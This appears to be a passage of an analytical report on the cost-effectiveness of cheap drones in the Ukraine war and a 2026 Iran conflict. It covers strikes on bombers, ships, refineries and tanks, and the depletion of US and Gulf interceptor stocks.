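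The exchange ratio should not affect the crew's decision, but it should worry the people who buy the weapons, because a ratio of 114 to 1 is a strong sign that the substation needs something cheaper to protect it. Cost per hit matters most to the Russian planner choosing between buying drones and buying missiles.

### Must the cheap attacker win?

The argument that cheap drones must eventually defeat expensive defences is roughly as follows. A cheap weapon keeps the cost of each hit low, and stopping it costs the defender more than launching it costs the attacker. The side that spends more in every exchange will run out of means first and lose, so an attacker who can keep launching will win.

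CSIS's *Drone Saturation* comes close to this position. It argues that states waging such campaigns do not need precision, only "volume, velocity, and the willingness to deploy cheap systems to break expensive defenses".

The first step fails when defences stop enough of the drones. A weapon that costs a tenth as much but gets through a tenth as often costs the same per hit. In January 2025, each hit by a $35,000 drone cost about $1 million, no cheaper than a hit by a Kh-22 missile.

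The claim that stopping a drone costs more than launching it holds when the defender fires Patriots, but not when it uses machine guns or $2,000 interceptors. *Drone Saturation* itself credits Ukraine with keeping a favourable exchange ratio, although it adds that the defence used up expensive Western missiles. This complicates the claim, because the attacker could be losing on price while still seriously depleting the defender's missile stock.

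Once damage is counted, a defender can spend more than the attacker and still come out ahead. Spending $4 million to save $14.4 million leaves the defender better off, whatever the drone cost. But a country can go bankrupt making worthwhile purchases. If Russia can threaten $20 million of damage for $35,000 as often as it likes, Ukraine may be right to fire every time and still be unable to afford it. The outcome then depends on the two sides' total resources, including what allies will pay, so it can't be determined from a calculation about a single drone.

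Comparing costs can mislead when supplies run out before money does. The defender may be worse off than the comparison suggests, because it may run out of missiles long before it runs out of funds. It may also be better off, because an attacker short of engines or trained crews cannot launch unlimited drones, however cheap they are. Anokhin found that Russian launches levelled off at around 5,300 a month from the summer of 2025, and suggested that production had reached its limit or that components were scarce.

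The argument also assumes fixed prices and hit rates, but both changed in Ukraine over the past year. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine's interception rate improved faster than Russia's launches grew, so fewer drones got through. Russia then used more of its faster, jet-powered drones, and the interception rate fell from 90.1 per cent in June to 86.8 per cent in July, which the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung says led to 160 more hits on infrastructure. Ukraine has since begun to adapt to the jets. To recover its hits, Russia had to give up much of the low price on which the argument depends, although Ukraine's defence against the jets is also becoming more expensive.

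Both *Drone Saturation* and *The Geography of Coercion* maintain that a drone can serve its purpose without hitting anything, because it sends people to shelters and forces the defender to protect more places. This burden is real, and none of the four measures captures it. Interceptors cannot prevent it either, because the sirens sound before anyone fires. But although Russia launched about 55,000 drones and almost 2,000 missiles in 2025 alone, CSIS found that the strikes had so far neither broken Ukraine's political cohesion nor forced a quick settlement.

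## Cheap drones against bombers, ships, refineries and tanks

Cheap drones do the most harm to expensive targets with three weaknesses. The target is stationary or slow, so a drone that takes hours to arrive will still find it. Its owner can't replace it quickly, whatever the budget. Its designers protected it against a different threat, such as missiles for a warship or shells fired from the front for a tank.

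Drones have hit bombers, warships, refineries and tanks, all of which have these weaknesses to different degrees. A target's price is a poor guide to how much its loss affects the war. Losing an expensive aircraft may matter little if the air force had almost stopped using it, while damage to one unit can shut down a whole refinery.

### Bombers on the ground

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian air bases with quadcopters hidden in containers on trucks. The trucks parked near four bases, from Olenya in the Arctic to Belaya in Siberia, and the drones took off at almost the same time. According to the defence publisher Janes, President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took a year, six months and nine days to prepare. The SBU claimed to have hit 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers and done about $7 billion of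 damage.

The bombers were parked in the open, protected by little more than car tyres laid across them. Russia's long-range air defences were of little use against small drones launched close to the runway.

The SBU said 41 aircraft were hit, but satellite images show far fewer destroyed. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) identified the wrecks of three Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers at Belaya. Janes (2025) published radar images of Olenya that show four more destroyed Tu-95MS bombers and an An-12 transport. The total is 12 aircraft, including 11 bombers, which matches the bomber count in Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*.

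Part of the gap comes from counting aircraft that were hit rather than destroyed. US officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *A dying breed* (2025) reports that CyberBoroshno, a Ukrainian group that studies public images, confirmed damage to 22. Even the number hit therefore looks closer to half the SBU's claim, though pictures may not show all the damage. The $7 billion figure is harder to check because nobody sells these bombers and Russia has not built a new Tu-95 since the early 1990s.

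At under $1,000 each, the 117 drones cost less than $117,000, or under $10,000 for each aircraft destroyed. That excludes the trucks, the containers and 18 months of work by intelligence officers. If those cost $10 million, an invented figure, Ukraine would have spent over $800,000 per aircraft destroyed, which is still very little for a bomber. The preparation matters more because it limits how often Ukraine can do this. Ukraine can't expect the same result from another $117,000 of drones the following month, because Russian guards now know to look inside trucks. The plan was also fragile. A truck heading for a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Far East, caught fire and exploded on the way.

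Russia moved many of its surviving bombers to Ukrainka, about 8,000 kilometres from the war. The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025) estimates that a Tu-95MS mission from there takes about 23 hours of flying, up from 4 or 5. Engine limits reportedly keep each aircraft to 200 flying hours a year, which would be enough for 40 to 50 of the old missions but only eight or nine of the new ones.

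Russian air raids still grew, from about 90 drones and missiles a day in January 2025 to 140 in August. Most were drones, which need no bomber, but Russia's bombers also flew more often than before the attack and launched more Kh-101 cruise missiles. Russia probably had more bombers than it needed for the missiles it could make. A modernised Tu-95MSM can carry eight Kh-101s, according to Ukrainska Pravda, so ten of these aircraft could launch 80 in a night. The Tu-22M3s mattered even less to the raids at the time, because Russia had launched their main missile, the Kh-22, only occasionally since February. Spiderweb also weakened a force that Russia keeps for nuclear war, and its effect may grow as the remaining Tu-95s wear out.

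Twelve days after Spiderweb, Israel opened its war against Iran partly with explosive drones that its intelligence service, the Mossad, had smuggled into the country. Israeli officials said agents sent the drones from a hidden base near Tehran to attack ballistic-missile launchers, while other teams fired guided weapons at air-defence batteries. Outsiders can't easily check how much the drones destroyed, because Israeli aircraft were bombing the same kinds of target that night.

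Israel's drones only needed to put a radar or launcher out of action for a few hours, which gave Israeli pilots time to arrive and do much heavier damage. Ukraine, by contrast, had no air force that could follow its quadcopters to Siberia. Israel reported losing no crewed aircraft over Iran in the 12 days of fighting, but that was due to the whole operation, including years of spying and a modern air force. Iranian police responded by searching vehicles and workshops for drones and arresting people they suspected of helping Israel.

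Other air forces were slow to protect their parked aircraft. Attacks during the 2026 war with Iran hit American refueling and early-warning planes in the open, according to CEPA's *One Year On, Ukraine's Airfield Blitz Still Echoes*.

### Ships

Ukraine had hardly any navy in 2022, so it built explosive boats. The best known, the Magura V5, is about 5.5 metres long, costs roughly $250,000 and carries around 300 kilograms of explosive. An operator steers it by satellite link. Its low hull is hard to pick out among the waves on radar. A warship's missiles are meant for aircraft and other missiles, so the crew has to stop the boats with guns, often at night and with several approaching at once. If one boat blows a hole in the ship's side, the next can aim for it.

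In February 2024, Ukraine said it had disabled a third of the Black Sea Fleet's warships, 24 ships and a submarine. That total covers all weapons, including the missiles that sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022. The best-documented successes of the sea drones came between 1 February and 5 March 2024, when they sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. Video from the drones shows the attacks.

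The fleet had moved many of its most valuable ships out of Sevastopol, its main base in occupied Crimea, before those sinkings. Satellite images showed them in Novorossiysk, further east, by early October 2023. Sea drones had raided Sevastopol a year earlier and damaged a landing ship off Novorossiysk in August 2023. In September, cruise missiles hit a dry dock with two vessels in it and then the fleet's headquarters. The drones and missiles together made Sevastopol too dangerous, and the later sinkings gave Russia good reason to stay away.

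Ukrainian military intelligence valued the *Ivanovets* at $60–70 million, so even an attack with ten Maguras would have cost less than a twentieth of the ship's price. However much Russia spent, its fleet could not bring in replacements from elsewhere, because Turkey had closed the straits into the Black Sea to Russian and Ukrainian warships in 2022.

The most important effect was that Russia's surviving ships withdrew from the western Black Sea. Russia left a deal on grain exports in July 2023 and threatened ships bound for Ukrainian ports, but its fleet could no longer safely patrol the area to enforce the threat. Ukraine opened its own shipping route along the coast in August. The fleet kept launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from further east, so the withdrawal helped Ukraine's trade much more than its air defence.

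Russia protected its harbours with floating barriers, put more machine guns on its ships and sent helicopters to hunt Ukraine's drone boats. Ukraine fitted some boats with anti-aircraft missiles, and on 31 December 2024 it said one had shot down a Russian helicopter. Each upgrade like this made the boats more expensive. Their price also doesn't include the reconnaissance needed to find a ship or the boats Ukraine lost while learning how to reach one.

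### Refineries and fuel

A refinery cannot be moved or hidden, and it is full of fuel. Its primary units heat crude oil and separate it into lighter and heavier parts, which other units turn into gasoline and diesel that meet the required standards. A drone's warhead is too small to flatten a refinery, but it can puncture a vital unit and start a fire that spreads the damage.

Late in 2025 there was good reason to doubt that Ukraine's long-range strikes would achieve much. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, used Ukrainian military data from that October and found that under 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range munitions had reached a target. Fewer still had any effect. Ukraine typically sent 100 to 150 drones, costing $20,000 to $80,000 each, against a well-defended site. About ten arrived, often doing minor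 damage that the Russians could quickly repair. A salvo therefore cost $2 million to $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that got through.

David Axe, writing for CEPA (2025), argued that Ukraine needed much bigger warheads. Ukraine had made about 130 raids on Russian oil that year, up from about 75 in 2024, yet Russian oil and gas exports had fallen by only 6 per cent. Axe calculated that the 15 drones that might get through in a large raid delivered no more explosive than two or three American Tomahawk missiles.

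In June 2026, Vakulenko reported in *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* that still only about 10 per cent of Ukraine's FP-1 drones were reaching their targets. But the manufacturer was making about 100 a day, enough for about ten to get through daily at that rate. Russia's refineries processed about 5.2 million barrels of oil a day at the end of March, but this fell by up to 700,000 barrels a day, or 13 per cent, in April and May.

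Ukraine attacked refineries 26 times in those two months, as often as in August and September 2025, when refining fell by 9 per cent. Each attack seems to have done more damage, though construction work at one large refinery also cut output in 2026. According to The Insider's *Running on empty* (2026), Ukrainian planners began to aim at the parts that are hardest to replace, and to hit refineries again as soon as repair crews had finished.

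RUSI's finding about arrivals therefore still held in June 2026, but it did not mean the campaign had to fail. If ten drones are enough to stop a refinery, ten arrivals will stop it whether Ukraine launched 20 or 200. A lower arrival rate makes the attack more expensive for Ukraine, but the damage depends on how many drones arrive, what they hit, and whether more arrive before the repairs are done.

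Vakulenko later estimated, in a debate recorded in Meduza's *Is Russia's fuel crisis a temporary squeeze* (2026), that a swarm of 200 drones every ten days could keep a refinery shut indefinitely. At that rate, keeping 15 refineries shut would take an average of 300 drones a day, which would cost $6 million to $24 million a day at RUSI's prices. Some estimates put Ukraine's launches in early August at around 350 a day against all kinds of targets, so Ukraine could have mounted such a campaign but would have had few drones left for other targets.

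Russian crews can fix minor damage in weeks, but a badly damaged primary unit takes months, and sanctions delay repairs that need foreign parts. During the 2025 campaign, analysts expected most repairs to be finished within three months, but S&P Global noted that drones had already shut one refinery again soon after it restarted. The Moscow refinery's two processing units had stood close together since a modernisation in 2020, and strikes in June 2026 knocked out both. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026) reported that the refinery would stay shut for at least six months, and one investment bank estimated that repairs could take a year and cost $1 billion.

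Estimates of how much refining Russia had lost by August varied widely. Vakulenko said 25 to 28 per cent, while the economic commentator Vyacheslav Shiryaev said 65 to 70 per cent. The analytics firm Kpler expected Russia to refine about 4 million barrels a day that month, compared with a normal 5.3 to 5.5 million, a loss of roughly a quarter. Shiryaev rejects such firms' estimates because he thinks they rely on official Russian data. Outsiders have had even less data since late September, when Moscow classified its remaining figures on refinery output, according to Voloshin (2026), in *Hitting diesel*.

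Ukraine's strikes eased for about two weeks in October, after President Trump announced an energy ceasefire that neither side acknowledged, and then resumed almost daily. By 18 November they had disrupted or stopped work at 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries and cut daily refining by 45 per cent since late October, according to *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The 45 per cent figure compares the worst days with a brief peak after the lull. Average refining in November up to then was only 5 to 10 per cent below September and October.

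Russia refined less oil in the second half of November than in the first. Kpler estimates that it refined 3.2 million barrels a day over the whole month, about 40 per cent below normal, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*. This was down from 4.2 million in October and the lowest since 1998–99. The refineries that Ukraine attacked have over 60 per cent of the country's capacity, but some of them were still running at a reduced rate, so counting all of that capacity as lost production overstates the damage.

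Russia's gasoline output fell by 24 per cent from October to November, according to industry sources cited in Meduza's *Russia's gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). Customers' reports to a fuel-finding app, analysed in Meduza's *Gasoline shortages return to Russia amid renewed Ukrainian strikes on oil refineries* (2026), suggest that shortages had returned to parts of the country by mid-November. The app attracts people who are having trouble finding fuel, so their reports are better evidence that shortages exist than of how widespread they are.

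Diesel matters more to an army, and Russia used to produce far more than it needed. In 2025 it made about 230,000 tonnes a day and used 125,000 to 150,000, according to estimates Voloshin gives. A source told Bloomberg that diesel production for most of November was over 35 per cent lower than in the same period of 2023. If output in 2023 was similar to 2025, production fell to at most 150,000 tonnes a day, so the surplus has almost gone. Russia, once the world's second-largest diesel exporter, imported more diesel in October and November than in the same months of any year since at least 2006.

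There is much less evidence that the shortages have weakened Russian troops. The military has priority for fuel, and Putin said in June that the strikes would not affect the front. A month later, volunteers reported that some units were short of several hundred litres of gasoline, which is a minor shortage. The refinery strikes also did not reduce Russia's income from crude oil at first. In the second half of April, Russia shipped about 3.8 million barrels of oil a day by sea, 500,000 more than its recent average, partly because damaged refineries could not process the extra crude. The war in Iran had also raised the price of oil.

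Attacks on ports were less effective that spring. Two weeks of strikes on the Baltic terminal at Ust-Luga hit 16 of its 54 storage tanks and halted shipments, but exports soon recovered. A port can keep operating without a burnt tank more easily than a refinery can without its processing unit. By November, though, strikes on ports were again restricting exports.

Russia has banned most fuel exports, bought gasoline from Belarus and India, and let companies sell a lower grade of gasoline as the standard one. Officials have also discussed building many small refineries, but *Building Mini-Refineries Will Not Solve Russia's Gasoline Crisis* (Vakulenko, 2026) argues that this is unlikely to happen. Protecting refineries better would help more, but Russia has too many sites to defend and too few air-defence systems. Ukraine has worsened that shortage by attacking Russian air defences and jammers.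 One investigator told the Kyiv Independent that such attacks had risen by 300 per cent in March and April 2026, with nearly 80 systems targeted. The cost of the refinery campaign should include those attacks, route planning and damage checks, none of which are covered by the price of an FP-1 drone.

### Tanks

Tanks have the first two weaknesses only in part, because they can move and Russia entered the war with thousands in storage. The third applies fully, because a tank's armour is thickest at the front, where its designers expected enemy tanks to aim, and an FPV pilot can fly a drone around it to hit the engine or the rear of the turret.

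Ukraine's General Staff claimed that Russia had lost about 10,900 tanks by June 2025. The volunteers at Oryx, who count only losses visible in photographs or video, had recorded about 4,000. Oryx's count is roughly a minimum, since some wrecks are never photographed or filmed. Neither total shows how many tanks were lost to drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated early in 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment of all kinds.

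Several weapons often contribute to destroying one tank. For example, a mine breaks a track, the crew runs, and an FPV drone burns the empty tank. In earlier wars, a recovery team might have towed such a tank away overnight and had it back in service within weeks. Drones now make towing so dangerous that an army can lose a tank because of a broken track.

Crews on both sides weld metal cages over their tanks. Most anti-tank charges form a narrow jet of metal that penetrates best when the charge explodes at the right distance from the armour. A cage sets off the charge too early, or catches the drone before its fuse touches anything solid. From spring 2024 some Russian crews covered the whole tank in sheet metal, creating what soldiers call "turtle tanks". The shell keeps out many drones but may prevent the turret from turning, which leaves the tank able to do little more than break through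 defences. Soldiers also hang nets over supply roads, and drone pilots look for gaps in them.

On average, a dozen or so FPV drones are enough to disable even a heavily protected vehicle, while a new tank costs millions. The cage helps mainly by giving the tank more time. At 20 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 5 kilometres in 15 minutes, and the defenders may not have a dozen drones and free pilots within reach in that time. If they do, the cage will probably not save the tank.

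In April 2024 American officials said that Ukraine had pulled its Abrams tanks back from the front because Russian drones found them too easily. Ukraine had lost five of the 31 that the United States had sent. The other 26 were intact but, for the time being, could not be used in assaults. Loss counts don't include this effect, and losses can even fall because drones are keeping tanks away from the front. Ukraine claimed far fewer Russian tank losses a month in late 2025 than a year earlier, probably because Russia was sending fewer tanks forward.

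Drones have not made tanks obsolete. Tanks are still useful as artillery, and commanders can send armour forward once they have suppressed the enemy's drones, as Ukraine did in Operation Vivaldi. Pickups, motorcycles and soldiers on foot are even more vulnerable, so an army that needs to cross open ground under fire has no obviously better option.

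## What Iran's drones and missiles cost the defenders

Iran attacked with both one-way attack drones and ballistic missiles in 2026, and the defenders needed different weapons to stop each. A Shahed drone is slow enough for a helicopter crew to shoot down with a gun. A ballistic missile climbs on a rocket and then dives at more than five times the speed of sound, so very few interceptors can stop it. The main American ones are the Patriot, the longer-range THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) and the Standard Missiles that warships carry.

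Nearly all the Patriot and THAAD interceptors that American crews fired were aimed at missiles, not drones. Commentators often combine the two threats and compare the total price of those interceptors with that of a $35,000 drone. Their conclusion that cheap drones drained the American arsenal is therefore mostly wrong.

### What Iran launched, and where

Iran launched its largest salvos at the start. Within four days it had fired over 2,000 drones and some 500 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, a count of American munitions at the April ceasefire. Park writes in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that Russia has routinely launched 700 drones and missiles a day, a rate Iran matched for perhaps two or three days. After a week, Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile launches by 90 per cent.

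Smaller attacks continued until the ceasefire. In an independent tally published in *DATA*, Jalal (2026) attributes at least 7,911 drones and missiles to Iran and its allies between 28 February and 7 April. The table shows the six countries with the clearest figures.

| Country attacked | Drones | Missiles | Drones as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2,221 | 546 | 80% |
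| Israel | about 765 | 585–600 | about 56% |
| Kuwait | 803 | 365 | 69% |
| Saudi Arabia | 846 | 85 | 91% |
| Bahrain | 477 | 188 | 72% |
| Qatar | 111 | 205 | 35% |

Other tallies are close for the Emirates but not for Saudi Arabia, where Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states* gives about 612 drones and 68 missiles. The Saudis reported interceptions as they happened, so anyone counting had to add up the individual reports.

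Many of Iran's targets were civilian, although Tehran said it was attacking American bases and interests. Nearly 70 per cent of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported shooting down in the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for specific oil facilities. ACLED (2026), which tracks armed conflicts, lists repeated attacks up to the end of July on Bahrain's refinery, main airport and port, and on Saudi refining and petrochemical plants at Jubail.

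### How many got through

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told Congress in May that American, Israeli and Arab forces had together intercepted over 6,000 drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. (Epic Fury is the American name for the operation.) Jalal's tally of launches contains fewer than 6,000 drones, which would put the drone interception rate above 100 per cent, so the two counts must use different rules.

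Estimates made during the war are more useful. JINSA, a Washington institute that works on US–Israeli security, estimated in *The Eroding Shield* (March 2026) that defenders had intercepted over 90 per cent of missiles and drones combined. Park cites Gulf reports that put the rate at 80 to 90 per cent, which the United States had not independently verified.

The Emirates published detections and interceptions separately for a while, which allows a better comparison. According to figures collected by Kiprinform, it had detected 253 ballistic missiles by 9 March. It shot down 233 of them, 18 fell into the sea and two landed on its territory. It had also detected 1,440 drones. It shot down 1,359 of those, and the other 81 came down inside the country. Fewer than 1 per cent of the missiles landed in the country, compared with 5.6 per cent of the drones.

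The Emirates also got better at stopping drones. In an early-March count by Mills (2026), 57 of the first 812 drones had landed, or 7 per cent. Of the next 628, 24 landed, or just under 4 per cent. The defenders may have learned quickly, or smaller salvos may have been easier to handle. Qatar faced far fewer drones and had stopped only three in four by 9 March, though it had stopped 93 per cent of the missiles.

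A few hits can still do great harm. Emirati authorities reported 13 people killed and 224 injured, according to 961today. Iranian attacks also killed and wounded American troops and extensively damaged bases. CSIS thinks the United States may have lost several of the AN/TPY-2 radars that find targets for THAAD batteries. The US military has received only 13 of these radars, so losing one may weaken the defence for longer than firing dozens of interceptors. In March the Americans may have moved THAAD parts from South Korea to replace destroyed equipment or used-up interceptors.

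The crowded sky also caused losses. On 1 March, during heavy Iranian fire, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to JINSA's analysis, reported by The Jerusalem Post.

### Which weapon used up the interceptors

The Pentagon keeps its interceptor stocks secret, so any split between interceptors fired at drones and those fired at missiles is an estimate. The estimate is easiest for THAAD, which is built to stop ballistic missiles. Most of the THAAD interceptors the United States used, more than 200, went to defend Israel from Iranian ballistic missiles, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026). American ships fired over 100 Standard Missiles for the same purpose. Israel used fewer than 100 of its own Arrow interceptors and about 90 of the shorter-range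 David's Sling, under a plan the two governments had agreed beforehand. Israel therefore saved its best interceptors by drawing on the American stock.

The Patriot can hit both drones and missiles, so it is harder to tell how many Patriots were used against each. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, said at a March hearing that the United States was shooting down drones with $4 million Patriots. CSIS says US forces rarely did this, though Gulf states may have in the first days of the war. Its November update attributes the fall in the US Patriot stock to use against ballistic missiles, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026).

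A rough calculation supports CSIS. Cooper counted 1,500 ballistic missiles, and firing two interceptors at each would have used 3,000. Estimates of American and Israeli use up to the ceasefire, including Patriots, THAADs and the ships' missiles fired for Israel, add up to only about 1,500 to 2,000. The Gulf states presumably fired most of the rest. The ballistic missiles alone can account for all the interceptors used, though some crews surely fired Patriots at drones.

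On 10 March, Ukraine's defence ministry said that Gulf countries had fired 800 Patriots in three days, more than the 600 Ukraine had fired in four years. *$6m fireworks* (2026) reports that the ministry later admitted its numbers covered only some advanced types. Even so, Mills's early-March count has 538 ballistic missiles across four Gulf states, so 800 Patriots would have been about one and a half per missile.

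The cost comparison depends heavily on how many interceptors crews fired at drones and how many at missiles. CSIS's figures imply that the United States used about 1,270 Patriots and 190 to 220 THAADs before the ceasefire. At $3.9 million and $15.5 million each, they cost roughly $8 billion. Six thousand drones at $35,000 each cost $210 million, which gives a ratio of 38 to 1 in Iran's favour, but this counts interceptors fired at missiles as part of the cost of stopping drones. A ballistic missile costs far more than a Shahed, so the ratio for missiles is much lower, though it probably still favours Iran.

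The drones also imposed high costs. The United States had too few cheap interceptors, so it and the Gulf states used helicopters, aircraft with guns, and air-to-air missiles. An AIM-120 costs about $1 million, or 29 times the price of a Shahed. An AIM-9X costs $447,000 in the latest American budget, less than half the figure CSIS used in its study of Ukraine, but still 13 times the price of a Shahed. CSIS thinks firing one of these missiles is better than letting the drone through, but doesn't consider it a long-term solution. Not every Iranian drone was cheap. Cooper said in May that the days of the $35,000 drone were over and that American forces now faced jet-powered drones with advanced sensors.

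### How many interceptors are left

The Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines produced the most quoted early figure, estimating that the United States used over 6,000 munitions in the first 16 days. Most of those were weapons for attacking Iran. According to Small Wars Journal's *Magazine depth* (2026), the total includes 402 Patriot and 198 THAAD interceptors, together about a tenth of it. The total also includes 535 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which are not part of the cost of defence because the United States chose to launch them.

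CSIS builds its estimates from published budget documents. It counts the missiles delivered over the past 20 years, which it assumes is their shelf life, and subtracts 5 per cent for tests and training, as well as those the United States used in earlier fighting or gave to Ukraine. To estimate wartime use, it combines Pentagon statements with Gulf reports of attacks, the number of batteries in the region and how crews have fired in the past. It estimates that crews fired 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots and 190 to 290 THAADs over the 39 days.

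The two estimates of Patriot use are hard to reconcile. If the United States fired 402 in the first 16 days, it must have fired another 658 to 1,028 in the remaining 23 to reach CSIS's range. Daily use would have risen from 25 to between 29 and 45, although Iran was launching far fewer missiles by then. Either Payne's figure is too low or CSIS's is too high. The THAAD estimates are consistent with each other and indicate that most of the use came early.

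CSIS revised its figures in July:

| Date | Patriots in US stock | THAAD interceptors in US stock |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | about 2,300 | 452 |
| At the April ceasefire | 1,030 | 232–262 |
| 27 July | 759–827 | 234–278 |

The Patriot stock fell by another 200 to 270 missiles after the ceasefire, even though some new ones arrived. The THAAD stock hardly changed, probably because deliveries roughly matched use. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* explains that earlier budget documents showed no THAAD deliveries to US forces until April 2027, but the newest ones show interceptors already arriving. This change may also be why CSIS raised its estimate of the prewar THAAD stock from about 360 to 452.

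In August CNN gave a much worse figure for THAAD, reporting that nearly 80 per cent of the interceptors had been used, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026). The top of CSIS's April range, 290 out of 360, is also 80 per cent, so much of the disagreement may be about the size of the original stockpile. Even CSIS's higher figures leave too few interceptors to load every US launcher once. The United States has eight THAAD batteries, each with six launchers that hold eight interceptors, so a full load takes 384, about 100 more than it has.

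*Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) gives the latest estimate, dated 10 November, and describes a few stocks as critically short. It estimates that two-thirds of the prewar Patriots and around half of the THAADs were used over nine months. Both figures are close to July's, as one would expect after months without heavy bombing.

American officials have given mixed accounts of how low US munitions stocks are. In August President Trump said that the country had "massive amounts" of munitions, but also that supplies of some types were "a little bit tighter". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said reports of dangerously low missile-defence stocks were untrue, though he had earlier said that restocking would take months for some weapons and years for others. An unnamed US official told ABC News that both Patriot and THAAD stocks were extremely low (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low',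 official says*, 2026). None of them gave stock figures, so CSIS's estimates remain the best public evidence.

### Why money does not refill the stock quickly

The United States received 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal 2026 and used more than 1,000 in the war, according to CSIS figures in Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap*. It used an average of about 33 a day during the 39-day campaign, and at that rate a year's deliveries would last just over five days.

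Lockheed Martin makes about 650 of the newest Patriot missiles a year, and roughly half go to other countries. It plans to raise that to 2,000, and THAAD production from 96 a year to 400. In late July the Army gave it a Patriot contract worth up to $58.6 billion, Army Times (2026) reported. But Park writes that the problem now is time rather than money. The factories are now delivering missiles that Congress funded in 2023. Officials need several months to sign a contract after Congress approves the money, the first missile takes about three years to arrive, and the rest of the order takes up to another year.

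The Army has asked for 3,203 Patriot interceptors in the fiscal 2027 budget, and the first should arrive in May 2029. CSIS forecast in May that Patriot and THAAD stocks would return to prewar levels in 2029 if the fighting did not resume, but the July battles then used up more Patriots. Prewar levels were also too low, since in 2025 the Pentagon reportedly had only a quarter of the Patriots its war plans required.

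### The Gulf states' stocks

Estimates for the Gulf states are even less reliable. JINSA said in March that the Emirates and Kuwait might have used about 75 per cent of their Patriot interceptors and Bahrain 87 per cent, but it based these figures on estimates of both pre-war stocks and the number fired.

*Race to the Bottom*, from the analyst's newsletter Missile Matters, shows how uncertain estimates of interceptor use and stocks are. The Emirates detected 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days. Defending against them would have taken about 410 interceptors at an average of 2.5 per missile, or 330 at two per missile. American crews based in the Emirates fired some of these, so Emirati forces used fewer than the total. The size of the Emirati stock is also a guess, because governments often buy only 50 to 80 per cent of the missiles that Washington authorises them to buy.

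JINSA's percentages are out of date because the United States has since refilled its partners' stocks. The replacements came from the same limited production, and the Gulf states will want more. In 2022 the Emirates ordered 96 THAAD interceptors, a full year's output at the current rate.

### The American copy of the Shahed

The United States also used cheap drones to attack Iran. Its Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is a copy of the Shahed-136. According to CSIS, LUCAS costs $35,000, has a range of about 800 kilometres and carries an 18-kilogram warhead, a third the weight of the original Shahed's.

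LUCAS fills a gap between two older American weapons. A JASSM cruise missile delivers 1,000 pounds from a safe distance for $2.6 million. A guided bomb with the same payload costs less than $100,000, but an aircraft has to carry it much closer to the target. Per pound of payload, LUCAS costs $875, the JASSM $2,600 and the bomb under $100. Within about ten days, American pilots could fly over much of Iran with few restrictions, and the bomb was then the cheapest way to destroy anything large. LUCAS makes more sense against a small, fragile target, such as a radar, where pilots would still be in danger.

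Cooper told senators that these drones had "flipped the cost curve in many ways" by making Iran use more expensive weapons against them (Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones*). Whether they did depends on how many expensive missiles Iran fired at them, and American and Israeli strikes had already wrecked much of its air defence. A drone that nobody fires at is still a cheap way to hit a target, but it doesn't use up the enemy's interceptors. CSIS also found that the United States had too few LUCAS drones to match Iran's or Russia's salvos. The drones also could not replace Patriot interceptors.

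### Did Iran exhaust its enemies cheaply?

Three days into the war, Bloomberg reported that the outcome might depend on which side ran out of munitions first, in an article reprinted as Business Standard's *Iran's Missile Math* (2026). Fox News (2026) reported JINSA's fuller argument that Iran's enemies were stopping nearly all of its drones and missiles, but would come under growing strain for as long as Iran could build these weapons faster than its enemies could build interceptors.

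Iran fired about 125 ballistic missiles a day at first. At that rate, it would have fired nearly 4,900 over 39 days. Stopping them with two interceptors each would have taken about 9,750 interceptors, more than four times the prewar American Patriot stock. The defenders avoided needing that many mainly because Iran did not sustain that rate.

The reason the firing stopped is therefore important. Israel's military said that by Day 16 it had disabled 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic-missile launchers. If that is roughly right, bombing launchers saved more Patriot interceptors than any factory could have supplied. But Park also suggests that Iran's command system broke down after its leaders were killed, and that Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles.

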